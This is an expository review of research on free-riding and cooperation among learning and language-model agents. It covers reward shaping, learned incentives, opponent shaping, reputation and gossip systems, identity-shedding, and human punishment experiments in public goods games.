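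In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) added the rewards of selected network neighbours to each agent's own reward. The choice of neighbours affected how often agents attacked each other in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Clean Up. Gao and Ventresca studied how behaviour changes and did not try to solve the dilemma.

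### Guilt, envy and target shares

Hughes and colleagues took another approach in 2018, when agents trained on their own reward usually failed in both worlds. They borrowed a model of human fairness from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which an agent loses utility when its reward differs from the others':

utility of i = r_i − α × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − β × (average amount by which i is ahead of others)

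Both averages include all the other agents. Agents that are not ahead count as zero in the α term, which the researchers loosely call envy, and agents that are not behind count as zero in the β term, which they loosely call guilt. In the standard example, an agent that withholds while the other three contribute earns 44 and is 20 ahead of each of them. Its utility is 44 − 20β, compared with 32 if it contributes, so the guilt term removes the incentive to free-ride when β is at least 0.6.

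This protection depends on how many others contribute. If only two others do, β must be at least 0.9, even without any envy. If only one does, β must be at least 1.8. If nobody else contributes, no amount of guilt is enough, because the agent has nobody to feel guilty towards. With enough guilt, it is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to contribute, but it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute.

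Agents in a simulated world receive rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. In Clean Up, groups of five guilty agents reached a high return, with two of them consistently cleaning. Guilt also gave free-riders early feedback, because they lost reward soon after eating more than the others. When the researchers delayed this penalty, its benefit disappeared.

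Envy did not improve results in Clean Up, but a single envious agent was enough to make a group of five harvest sustainably. The agents could fine one another, which took 1 unit of reward from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target. The envious agent fined those who harvested too much, and the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained.

Social value orientation, which McKee and colleagues brought to learning agents in 2020, gives each agent a target for how its reward should compare with everyone else's. The comparison is an angle, θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward), and the agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target. At 0° the agent aims to be the only one with a reward, at 45° it aims for equality, and at 90° it aims for everything to go to the others. *SocialJax* reports these returns:

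| Target angle | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0.02 | 0.06 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Commons Harvest, no walls | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |

Aiming for equality, a target of 45°, achieved very little, probably because the formula gives agents no extra reason to contribute. In the standard example, four agents with 20 each are as equal as four with 32 each.

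A target of 90° has the opposite problem. In the open orchard, agents with this target left about 38 apples on the map but earned only 255, while agents with a common reward left 24 and earned 420. Guo and colleagues found that altruistic agents sometimes avoided picking apples so that others could have them, and in extreme cases nobody picked any. Counting only the remaining apples would make the 90° agents look more cooperative than the common-reward agents, even though they earned less.

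### Rewards for influencing others

In 2018, Jaques and colleagues proposed a reward that doesn't require agents to see what the others earn. An agent receives a bonus when its action changes what another agent is likely to do. The bonus depends on how much the other agent's probabilities for its next action, given what the first agent did, differ from their average over everything the first agent might have done. If they don't differ, the action had no influence and earns no bonus.

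Agents with this bonus earned significantly more as a group in both Clean Up and Harvest than agents without it. In one Clean Up run, the influencing agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movements showed the other agents where apples had grown outside their field of view.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can also be harmful. They reduced this risk by giving the bonus only for influence through messages, which a listener can ignore if they don't help it. In Clean Up, agents did best when their messages were trained only on the influence bonus, not on the reward for apples.

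But the bonus doesn't directly reward contributing. In a single round of the public goods game, the agents choose at the same time, so no agent's contribution can influence another's, and withholding remains the best choice. The improvement in Clean Up may have come largely from better coordination.

### Gifts and learned incentives

An agent could also reward others for contributing. In the simplest version, called gifting, an agent can take an action that gives some of its reward to another agent. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains why agents struggle to learn this. A gift lowers the giver's reward immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many rounds of training. By then the episode is over, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode.

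A game called Escape Room demonstrates this. In the two-agent version, an agent that pulls a lever loses 1 point of reward but lets the other leave through a door and receive 10. Neither agent learned to pull the lever when they couldn't give each other rewards. When giving a reward was added as an ordinary action, the pair sometimes succeeded, but results varied greatly between training runs.

Yang and colleagues therefore designed an agent called LIO, short for Learning to Incentivize Others. In addition to its policy, it has an incentive function, a neural network that sees what the other agents do and decides how much reward to give each of them. Training repeats four steps:

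1. The agents play an episode and receive rewards from the environment and from each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy on the sum of these rewards.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environmental reward in the second episode, minus the cost of the gifts it gave in the first.

The calculation in step 4 tracks how a gift changes the recipient's policy and how that change affects the giver's later reward, so LIO can learn the value of a gift that has no effect within the episode. In Escape Room, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total reward of 9. In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one agent specialised in cleaning, while the other harvested almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of agents under central control and exceeded that of inequity-averse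 agents, which learned to clean but then competed for the apples.

The incentive function could get worse later in training. After about 40,000 episodes, the harvester also rewarded its partner for firing the cleaning beam and missing the waste. By then the partner nearly always hit the waste, so the harvester had stopped seeing misses.

Paying agents to contribute is harder to sustain in a larger group. In the standard example, a contributor needs at least 0.6 per token to make up for its loss, but each of the other agents gains only 0.4 from that token, so none will pay the full 0.6 alone. If two or three of them split the payment, they would all gain, but each would prefer the others to pay, so the payments are also a public good. This problem doesn't arise in two-agent Clean Up, where the agent that pays for the cleaning also eats nearly all the apples.

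### Shaping how other agents learn

LIO is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent benefits itself by influencing how others learn. An earlier method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), does this through the agent's ordinary actions instead of gifts. While an ordinary learner improves its policy against its partner's current policy, a LOLA agent predicts how its partner's next learning step will change the partner's policy, and chooses the policy that will earn the most after that change. Two LOLA agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can learn to reciprocate, because each takes into account that punishing defection teaches the other not to defect.

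*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applied the idea to language models for the first time. Its method, ShapeLLM, gives agents the information they need through structured prompts and doesn't require a mathematical model of how the co-player learns. One agent acts as the shaper while its co-player keeps learning from their games. The study found that language-model agents can steer each other's learning through interaction alone.

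Shaping only works on agents that are still learning, not on those whose behaviour is fixed after training. It also serves the shaper's interests, which may not favour cooperation. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. The pair's joint payoff was about −3, compared with −2 when both agents used LIO and cooperated.

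### Making contribution the only equilibrium

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, redesigned the public goods game for teams of language models and proved that, under certain conditions, contributing is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. In their system, MAC-SPGG, agents work on a task one after another. Each sees the previous agent's output, or all the earlier outputs, and the last agent's answer is the team's answer. Agent i receives

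reward of i = −cost_i + (ρ/n) × C − P (only if C is below B) + γ × (c_i/B) × C

Here C is the score of the final answer, B is the score the team needs, and n is the number of agents. The first two terms resemble the ordinary public goods game, with ρ as the multiplier. P is a penalty that every agent receives if the team fails. The last term is a bonus that grows with both the agent's own score, c_i, and the team's.

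The proof requires the penalty and the bonus to be large enough. It also requires ρ/n to exceed the cost of a small improvement in quality, even at the highest quality. This second condition alone makes it worthwhile for the last agent to improve the answer, because that agent's own score is the team's score. The last agent's situation resembles a public goods game with r above N, where there is no dilemma. The bonus matters more for earlier agents, whose work may have little effect on the final answer.

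In the standard example, contributing becomes the dominant strategy if each contributed token earns a bonus of just over 0.6. A trainer can add this bonus at no cost, but independent agents would have to fund it. For 80 tokens, the bonuses would total just over 48, slightly more than the group gains from full contribution.

Liang and colleagues tested the system with three small models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They did not retrain the models themselves. They used the redesigned reward to train a separate policy for each agent, which adjusts how its model generates text. The table shows accuracy for three copies of Qwen3-8B on school maths problems (GSM8K) and general knowledge questions (MMLU):

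| What each agent sees | Redesigned reward | Maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous output only | No | 77% | 71% |
| Previous output only | Yes | 94% | 78% |
| All earlier outputs | No | 74% | 68% |
| All earlier outputs | Yes | 95% | 80% |

The improvement is large, but a single Qwen model already solved 89% of the maths problems, or 92% with a few worked examples in its prompt. Without the new reward, the team did worse than one of its members alone. In teams of different models, maths accuracy fell to 61–72% when the smallest model came last, because its answer became the team's answer.

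These results measure accuracy and the amount of text used, not how much effort each agent made. The reward may have reduced free-riding, or it may only have taught the agents to use each other's work better. The design also needs a score for each agent's contribution, so the trainer would have no basis for the bonus in a team where members' separate efforts are hidden.

### Would anyone adopt the altered reward?

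Suppose four companies each deploy one agent in the standard example, and each decides whether to train its agent to give the others' gains a weight above 0.5. An agent trained this way contributes regardless of what the others do, so the training always leaves its company 12 tokens worse off, the same amount an agent loses by contributing. The companies therefore face the same dilemma their agents would have faced.

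Willis and colleagues raise this objection in their work on minimal transfers, warning that added rewards of this kind "may not be rational to adopt" for independent agents. Hughes and colleagues also admit that their guilty agents are easy to exploit, and that nearly the whole group must feel guilt for cooperation to last in Clean Up. A designer must therefore choose between agents with a fixed concern for others, which keep contributing and are exploited, and guilty agents, which may stop contributing when they meet free-riders, protecting themselves but ending the cooperation.

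A single agent whose reward is left unchanged does more damage in some environments than in others. In the open version of Commons Harvest, Guo and colleagues found that one agent trained on its own reward severely reduced the returns of agents trained on a common reward, because it picked patches down to the last apple. When walls divided the orchard into two rooms, it took more than one such agent to cause similar harm, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

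Competition between users could then spread the unaltered version. Something similar happened in the simulation of 512 users described earlier, where selfish prompts came to dominate large groups as users copied those with higher payoffs.

The objection is weak when one developer trains every agent and cares only about the team's result, as in ReMA and MAC-SPGG. It also applies less to learned incentives, because LIO agents reward others only when they expect to gain from it. The risk with LIO is instead that an agent using it may exploit one that doesn't. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent this.

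Exchanging rewards doesn't stop free-riding by itself. An agent that gives away 60% of its reward while the others give nothing keeps only 8 of its 20 tokens, and the others still have no reason to contribute. If three agents exchange slightly more than 60% among themselves, all three contribute and earn 24 each, but the fourth agent earns 44 and would get only 32 by joining. All four benefit from joining if the exchange takes effect only when everyone agrees, because each then chooses between 32 and 20. This requires a binding agreement, so that no agent can keep its rewards once the others have contributed.

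## Can reputation make free-riding costly?

Reputation may deter free-riding even when the same agents don't meet repeatedly and have no binding agreement. If agents can learn how a stranger has treated others, a free-rider can lose the help of agents it has never met. Helping those with a record of helping others is called indirect reciprocity.

### The donation game

Researchers study indirect reciprocity with the donation game, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund analysed in 1998. Agents meet in pairs of one donor and one recipient. The donor can give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. Partners then change, so the recipient can never return the help. In a single round, refusing to help is the donor's dominant choice.

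Now suppose donors help everyone except agents they know to have refused before, and let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. An agent that always helps pays c as a donor and gets b as a recipient. An agent that never helps pays nothing, but gets b only from donors who don't know its record. Helping therefore pays when

b − c > (1 − q) × b, or q > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, a helper earns 2 over one turn as donor and one as recipient. A refuser earns 2.4 if a fifth of donors know its record and 1.5 if half do. The two earn the same when a third of donors know the refuser's record. In *Dissociative Identity*, a critique of reputation systems for AI agents, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) point out that, because of this threshold, helping can earn more than refusing only if enough donors can find out who has helped.

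Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, proved a similar condition for patience. If every action becomes public and agents alternate between the two roles, helping can be an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least c/b, because a donor gives up c now and receives b a round later. Together, the two conditions make helping worthwhile when δ × q is at least c/b, where δ is the probability of another round. At δ = 0.9, records must reach 37% of donors instead of 33%. If agents know which round is last, backward induction still eliminates cooperation, even if every action is public.

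Refusing to help a free-rider also saves the donor c. Donors therefore lose nothing by punishing this way, unlike agents that pay to impose fines.

### Judging a refusal

An agent that refuses to help a free-rider acts just as the free-rider did, so observers need a rule for telling the two apart. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, simulated a population of 100 under four classic rules. Each member always helped, never helped or helped only those with a good reputation, and members tended to copy strategies that earned more. The recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up, and everyone held the same opinion of each member.

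| Rule | Helping a good agent | Refusing a good agent | Helping a bad agent | Refusing a bad agent | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | 75% |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | 96% |

Image scoring rates donors only on whether they help, so it penalises those who rightly refuse to help a bad agent. With b = 3 and c = 1, a donor that refuses saves 1 but may lose 3 when it next needs help. A self-interested donor will therefore help the bad agent to protect its own record, and free-riding goes unpunished. If donors refuse anyway, each justified refusal gives another agent a bad record, so a single mistake can start a chain of refusals. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that image scoring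 is evolutionarily unstable in this kind of population.

Simple standing removes the penalty for a justified refusal. But it also gives a good reputation to donors that help free-riders, which may explain why stern judging did better. Under shunning, a donor that meets an agent with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever it does, so bad reputations spread.

Zhu and colleagues extended their proof to a game in which recipients report what donors did, but the extension doesn't distinguish justified refusals from free-riding. In the strategy they describe, recipients report every refusal, and donors refuse anyone with a reported refusal. A donor in good standing would lose that standing by refusing a known free-rider, so it would do better to help. Judging the reports by simple standing, which doesn't penalize refusing a free-rider, and letting each new report replace the last would repair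 the proof.

The best rule changes when observers form their own opinions. Suppose one observer thinks a recipient is good and another mistakenly thinks it is bad. Under stern judging, they will disagree about the donor whether it helps or refuses, and then about the next player who decides whether to help that donor. Under simple standing, they disagree only if the donor refuses. Under image scoring, they always agree because the recipient's reputation doesn't matter. Image scoring can therefore work without the shared record that stern judging depends on.

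Pires and colleagues found this trade-off in language models' judgements. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or bad reputation. All but one of the models generally approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. They differed over how to judge someone who helped or refused a bad person. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to move towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. In simulation, its judgements produced the most cooperation when opinions were public and almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements, which were close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both cases.

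Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background the names suggested, and the setting of the story mattered more. The researchers then told four models that their judgements could affect others' choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four moved towards image scoring, which is a poor choice where everyone shares one record. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge differently.

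### Excluding free-riders from a group

Withholding contributions hurts every member of a public goods game, but reputation can still matter if the group decides who takes part. If the three contributors in the standard example expel the free-rider, they earn 32 each instead of 24, while the free-rider keeps only its own 20. Expulsion is as harsh as grim trigger for the free-rider, but it doesn't hurt the contributors. They benefit here because the multiplier stays at 1.6 and they no longer share the pool with the free-rider. If the return per token stays at 0.4 instead, they earn 24 with or without the free-rider, so deterrence is their only reason to expel it.

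An expelled agent may look for another group. Let q be the chance that three new contributors know its record and turn it away. A persistent free-rider earns 44 in each round that a group admits it and 20 in other rounds, while an agent that always contributes earns 32. If its first group admits it, free-riding earns no more than contributing when δ × q is at least 0.5. This is another form of the condition from the donation game, since contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 12, a place among three contributors is worth 24, and 12/24 is 0.5.

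Agents can also learn to use records when they choose partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained selfish learning agents on a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent picked a partner after seeing only what every other agent had done in its latest game, and the chosen agent could not refuse to play. The agents learned to defect when they were paired at random, but when they could choose partners, they cooperated most of the time after about 15,000 episodes.

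Letting agents choose their partners made exploitation easier at first, as agents learned to find cooperators and defect against them. But cooperators also attracted more games, which gave them more chances to earn, and some agents learned to defect against partners with a record of defecting. Exploitation then became less profitable, and most agents settled on copying their partner's last action. The result depended on how often agents tried random actions during training. Too few random actions held back the move to cooperation, while more of them brought cooperation sooner but at a lower level.

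### Gossip among language-model agents

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) presents RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of 20 language-model agents. After an encounter, an agent writes an assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1. It can share the assessment as gossip, and it decides whether to keep the partner for future encounters. An agent that hears gossip rates its credibility, based partly on the reputation of the agent spreading it.

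The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o mini in three settings. Agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary programme to reduce electricity use, or invested money with a partner who could break an agreement about dividing the proceeds. The programme is a public good, because lower demand helps everyone while each participant bears the inconvenience. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

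| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four points. In the electricity setting, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so it did little to warn others about free-riders. Most of the improvement came from agents judging their own partners and cutting ties with bad ones, which is closer to direct retaliation than to reputation among strangers.

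The prompts for the prisoner's dilemma also told ten of the agents that they were altruistic and cooperative, and the other ten that they were self-interested. The altruistic agents alone did not sustain cooperation, which fell to 9% without RepuNet. With RepuNet, many of the self-interested agents must have cooperated too. If all 20 agents played equally often, the self-interested ones cooperated at least 86% of the time. But the altruistic agents may have made a good reputation worth having, and the experiment did not test a group without them.

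Earlier, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied how cooperation evolves among language-model agents. Zhu and colleagues note that those agents had central access to information about others' interactions and played games with a known end. Their system, ALIGN, has neither feature, and it includes no built-in altruists. They prompt every agent to maximise its own long-term payoff in a donation game that continues indefinitely and in which no pair meets twice. After each decision, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

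| Model | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

These results are better evidence for indirect reciprocity than RepuNet's, because no donor could expect to meet the recipient again. The three lowest rates with gossip varied widely between runs. Each agent also made only four decisions as a donor, and the prompt reminded donors that everyone could read the recipient's message. Agents might have helped less without that reminder.

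Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives, not less cooperative. The four models they class as reasoning models, the last four in the table, never helped without gossip and mostly refused to help when the game had a known end. But two of the chat models never helped without gossip either. With gossip, the reasoning models helped 85% of the time and the chat models 87%.

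The gossip also withstood some attacks. Agents gradually stopped helping a member that always refused to help. When two members always refused, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest, honest agents still earned more than the attackers with most models. Cooperation fell sharply when recipients could post only a 0 or a 1 with no agreed meaning. Even after the researchers explained what the digits meant, several models did worse than with open messages. Reputation performed weakly in CoopEval, however.

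### Learning what a reputation is worth

A learning agent has a harder task than a language model that can read about the value of a good reputation. The learning agent saves c as soon as it refuses to cooperate, but the resulting loss comes later, from agents who weren't there. Lin and colleagues call this the influence attribution problem. In one earlier study they describe, learning agents that could see public reputation labels did not develop cooperation from scratch. They needed either some members with fixed strategies or an extra reward.

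Lin and colleagues' own method, the reciprocity gradient, needs no extra reward. The learner observes how others act and judge, and builds a model of each. It then calculates how a small change in its behaviour would affect its reputation, and through that the help it receives and its total reward. The learner uses the same calculation to decide what to say about others.

In the main test, the learner faced one partner that always defected and another that gave more when its own reputation and the recipient's were both good. The learner earned 99% of the reference reward for full cooperation, while agents trained with standard learning methods ended up giving almost nothing. When each pair met only once in each role per episode, the learner's reward fell to 79% of the reference, and its gossip no longer varied with what the donor had done. Part of its success therefore depended on meeting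 the same partners repeatedly.

The other agents in these tests did not learn, so the results show how one newcomer adapts to an established population, not how a group of learners comes to cooperate. The newcomer may also cooperate only as much as it has to. In a prisoner's dilemma against two stern judges, it learned to exploit partners in good standing.

### Using reputation to assign work

A group can also use past performance to decide who gets which task. DART, a system by Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), scores each agent on its skills, reputation and workload, and agents with higher scores are more likely to get the next task. Reputation rises with successful, high-quality work and falls with failures and suspicious results. In five runs of 150 tasks with 19 agents, choosing agents by skill alone led to success on 89.1% of tasks. Adding reputation raised this to 90.4%, a gain smaller than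 the variation between runs. The full system, which adds workload limits, incentives and detection of suspicious behaviour, reached 93.3%.

The assignment formula helps explain the small gain. If the three parts of the score have equal weight, a perfectly suited agent with a reputation of 0.8 is only about 10% more likely to get a task than an otherwise identical agent with a reputation of 0.5. An agent whose reputation falls therefore misses out on few tasks unless the system excludes it altogether.

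Kumal and colleagues tested exclusion by adding three saboteurs that began corrupting their work in round 30. DART took two rounds to expel the saboteur that corrupted all its work, 11 rounds to expel the one that corrupted 70%, and 20 rounds to expel the one that corrupted 60%. It expelled no honest agents. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it. A free-rider could do the same by shirking only occasionally. The experiment measures reliability rather than free-riding, since the 19 ordinary agents had no reason to save effort.

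### Agents that can shed their record

All these designs depend on a record staying attached to the agent that earned it. Ren and colleagues' agents, for example, had fixed names and could not return under new ones. Outside an experiment, whoever runs an agent can copy, rename or restart it within seconds. Friedman and Resnick showed that names that are easy to replace limit cooperation among people, and AI agents' names are even easier to replace.

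Hu and colleagues argue that reputation cannot work for current language-model agents. They list eight conditions for a working reputation system. An agent must keep its identity, behave consistently, interact repeatedly and be harmed by a bad reputation. Others must be able to observe it, remember what it did and learn from what happens to it, and a new identity must be hard to get. Human bodies roughly guarantee these conditions, because a person can't easily become someone else. A language-model agent combines a model, a prompt, tools and a memory, and its operator can replace any of them while keeping the agent's name.

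An operator can escape or misuse a reputation record by swapping the model or prompt behind a trusted name, abandoning a bad name and starting again, or copying a trusted agent's behaviour and altering the copy. An agent could also complete thousands of small tasks honestly within hours, then cheat on one large task. *Position*, a 2025 paper, argued that language-model agents lack a stable identity and that developers should measure how stable an agent's identity is before and after deployment.

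The threshold q > c/b requires only that a bad record lowers the payoff of whoever determines the agent's behaviour. This weakens Hu and colleagues' argument that punishment fails because an agent cannot suffer and doesn't learn permanently from being punished. ALIGN's agents had no bodies and no lasting training from one round to the next, yet they helped more when a public record affected their future payoffs. An operator who loses customers also has a reason to change the agent. A more serious problem arises if new names are easy to get, because both agent and operator can then avoid the loss from a bad record.

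*Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses this choice between keeping a reputation and abandoning it. The remedies it considers for easily replaced identities include a re-entry cost, exclusion and legal liability.

In the standard example, a free-rider that could join three new contributors under a fresh name every round would earn 44 per round, minus the price of the name, while an honest contributor would earn 32. As a rough estimate, a new name must therefore cost at least 12 to make free-riding no more profitable than contributing. An honest newcomer would recover a price of 12 in one round, because it earns 12 more in the group than alone.

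A refundable deposit is easier on honest agents. If the group catches free-riders half the time, a deposit of 24 deters them even without memory of past behaviour. DART's registry requires deposits of this general kind. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but object that the deterrence then comes from money rather than reputation. That doesn't matter to a group that only wants contributions. The harder problem is that the deposit has to match the most an agent could gain by cheating, and somebody has to establish that the agent cheated, which is difficult when effort is hidden.

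Another reply is to give every agent a permanent identifier, like the tail number of an aircraft. Hu and colleagues answer that an operator can change an agent without anyone noticing, while an aircraft can be inspected. ERC-8004, a registry of agents on the Ethereum blockchain, links an identity to a digital wallet, not to the agent's software. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined this registry on three blockchains. It found that most registered identities were placeholders rather than working agents, and that manipulation of reputations through fake identities was widespread. It recommends accepting feedback only from verifiable interactions and making it more expensive to influence a score as the stakes rise.

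*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes keeping lasting, signed records of misbehaviour and letting agents stake their reputation as collateral. Neither measure deters an agent that can abandon its identity without penalty. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes to address this by cryptographically tying an agent's identity to the model that is actually running, and by assigning liability for the agent's actions.

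Hu and colleagues also favour tying identity to the agent's full configuration, then re-evaluating the agent and resetting its reputation after any change. This would stop an operator from running a different agent under a trusted name. But it could make a bad record easier to escape, because the operator could reset it by changing one word of the prompt. To prevent this, either the record of misbehaviour would have to follow the operator, or newcomers would have to start with a low reputation.

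Holding operators responsible would also cover all the copies they run. Hu and colleagues agree that this can work for today's commercial services, where the operator is usually identifiable. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, and when an agent keeps running without an owner. One proposal they discuss would create companies that humans own and AI systems run, so that each agent's actions trace back to an owner with something to lose.

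## Can punishment stop free-riding, and who pays for it?

A bad reputation hurts a free-rider only if the free-rider later needs help from agents that know about it. A fine takes effect immediately, so it could deter even an agent that will never meet the group again. In the standard example, an agent gains 12 by withholding its 20 tokens, and a fine of just over 12 removes that gain. But imposing a fine usually costs the punisher something. Economists call it peer punishment when group members pay to fine one another.

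In many experiments, each token spent on a fine removes three from the target, so a fine of just over 12 costs just over 4. Suppose one contributor pays this and the free-rider contributes in full in the next round. Each of the three contributors then earns 32 instead of 24, so even the one that paid for the fine gains more than it spent. But the other two gain 8 without paying, so each contributor would rather leave the fine to somebody else. This is second-order free-riding, in which an agent contributes to the good but leaves others to pay for punishing those who don't.

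In the last round, or among agents that won't meet again, the fine brings no later benefit, so no self-interested agent will pay for it. The threat of a fine won't deter a free-rider that knows this. Large groups have a similar problem even in a long game. With 100 agents and the same multiplier, imposing the fine costs about 6.6 tokens, while one agent's renewed contribution brings each of the others only 0.32 per round. The punisher would need 21 rounds to recover the cost.

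### Why people pay to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play the standard example for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group, while others joined a new one every round. In the rounds with punishment, students saw each other's contributions and could then assign punishment points. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round. Assigning one point cost 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. Three points are enough to deter a lone free-rider earning 44 tokens. One contributor would pay 4 tokens to assign all three, but three contributors assigning one each would pay only 1 token apiece.

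| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The students knew when the game would end, so backward induction predicts that none of them would contribute or punish. But they did punish, and the further someone's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more punishment points that person received. In groups that kept the same members, 89% of the punishments given to people who had kept some tokens led to a higher contribution in the next round.

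Hope of a later benefit doesn't explain the fines, because people punished free-riders just as heavily in two further sessions where nobody met the same person twice. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. They asked other students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest had given 14 to 18, and the median anger was 6 on a 7-point scale. In *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2008) found that people pay to fine others even when the fines stay hidden until the session is over, which suggests that they enjoy punishing. If so, the enjoyment offsets some of the cost of punishing, which makes second-order free-riding less tempting.

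### Choosing a group with sanctions

People can also come to prefer living under sanctions. In an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006, 12 people at a time played 30 rounds, choosing between two groups before each round. Both groups played a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or fine each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a fine took away three. At first, only 37% chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less on average than the others (39 tokens against 44). By the last round, 93% had chosen it. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51, while the few people in the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 42.

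Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The results from five laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of participants ended up in the group with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw that group's earnings advantage could have been due to chance.

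Only about a fifth of the high contributors punished low contributors. Most of the others were second-order free-riders, who contributed but left the punishing to others. The groups still thrived, so a group may need only a few members who are willing to pay to punish.

### Fines against contributors

Players in these games can also fine people who contribute. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the standard example in 16 cities with 1,120 students, in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. Each unit a player spent on a fine took three units from the person fined. They define antisocial punishment as fining someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. It occurred in every city, and in some, people fined high contributors as heavily as free-riders.

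| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no significant difference to contributions. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). A low contributor has less reason to give more if giving more also attracts fines.

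Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is the most likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players didn't know who had fined them but would naturally suspect high contributors, and people who received more fines in one round imposed more antisocial fines in the next. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging.

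### When punishment costs more than it gains

Even fines that hit only free-riders destroy wealth. In the standard example, a punisher spends 4 tokens to remove 12 from a free-rider, so the group loses 16. A free-rider who starts contributing adds 12 tokens to the group's total each round, so the group comes out ahead only if the fine keeps them contributing for at least two rounds.

Punishment therefore tends to cost more at the start. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with punishment earned roughly 40% less in the first round than groups without it. With punishment, groups with stable membership were earning more by the fourth round, and groups with changing members by the ninth. Gächter, Renner and Sefton later compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, with fines again at 1:3. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a University of Nottingham summary, punishment was moderately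 harmful in the short games and highly beneficial in the long ones, where the possibility of a fine was usually enough to keep people contributing.

A long game doesn't always make punishment worthwhile. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 people. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what players earn when nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn when everybody does. A second set of experiments tested the findings of the first. At the extremes, punishment lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

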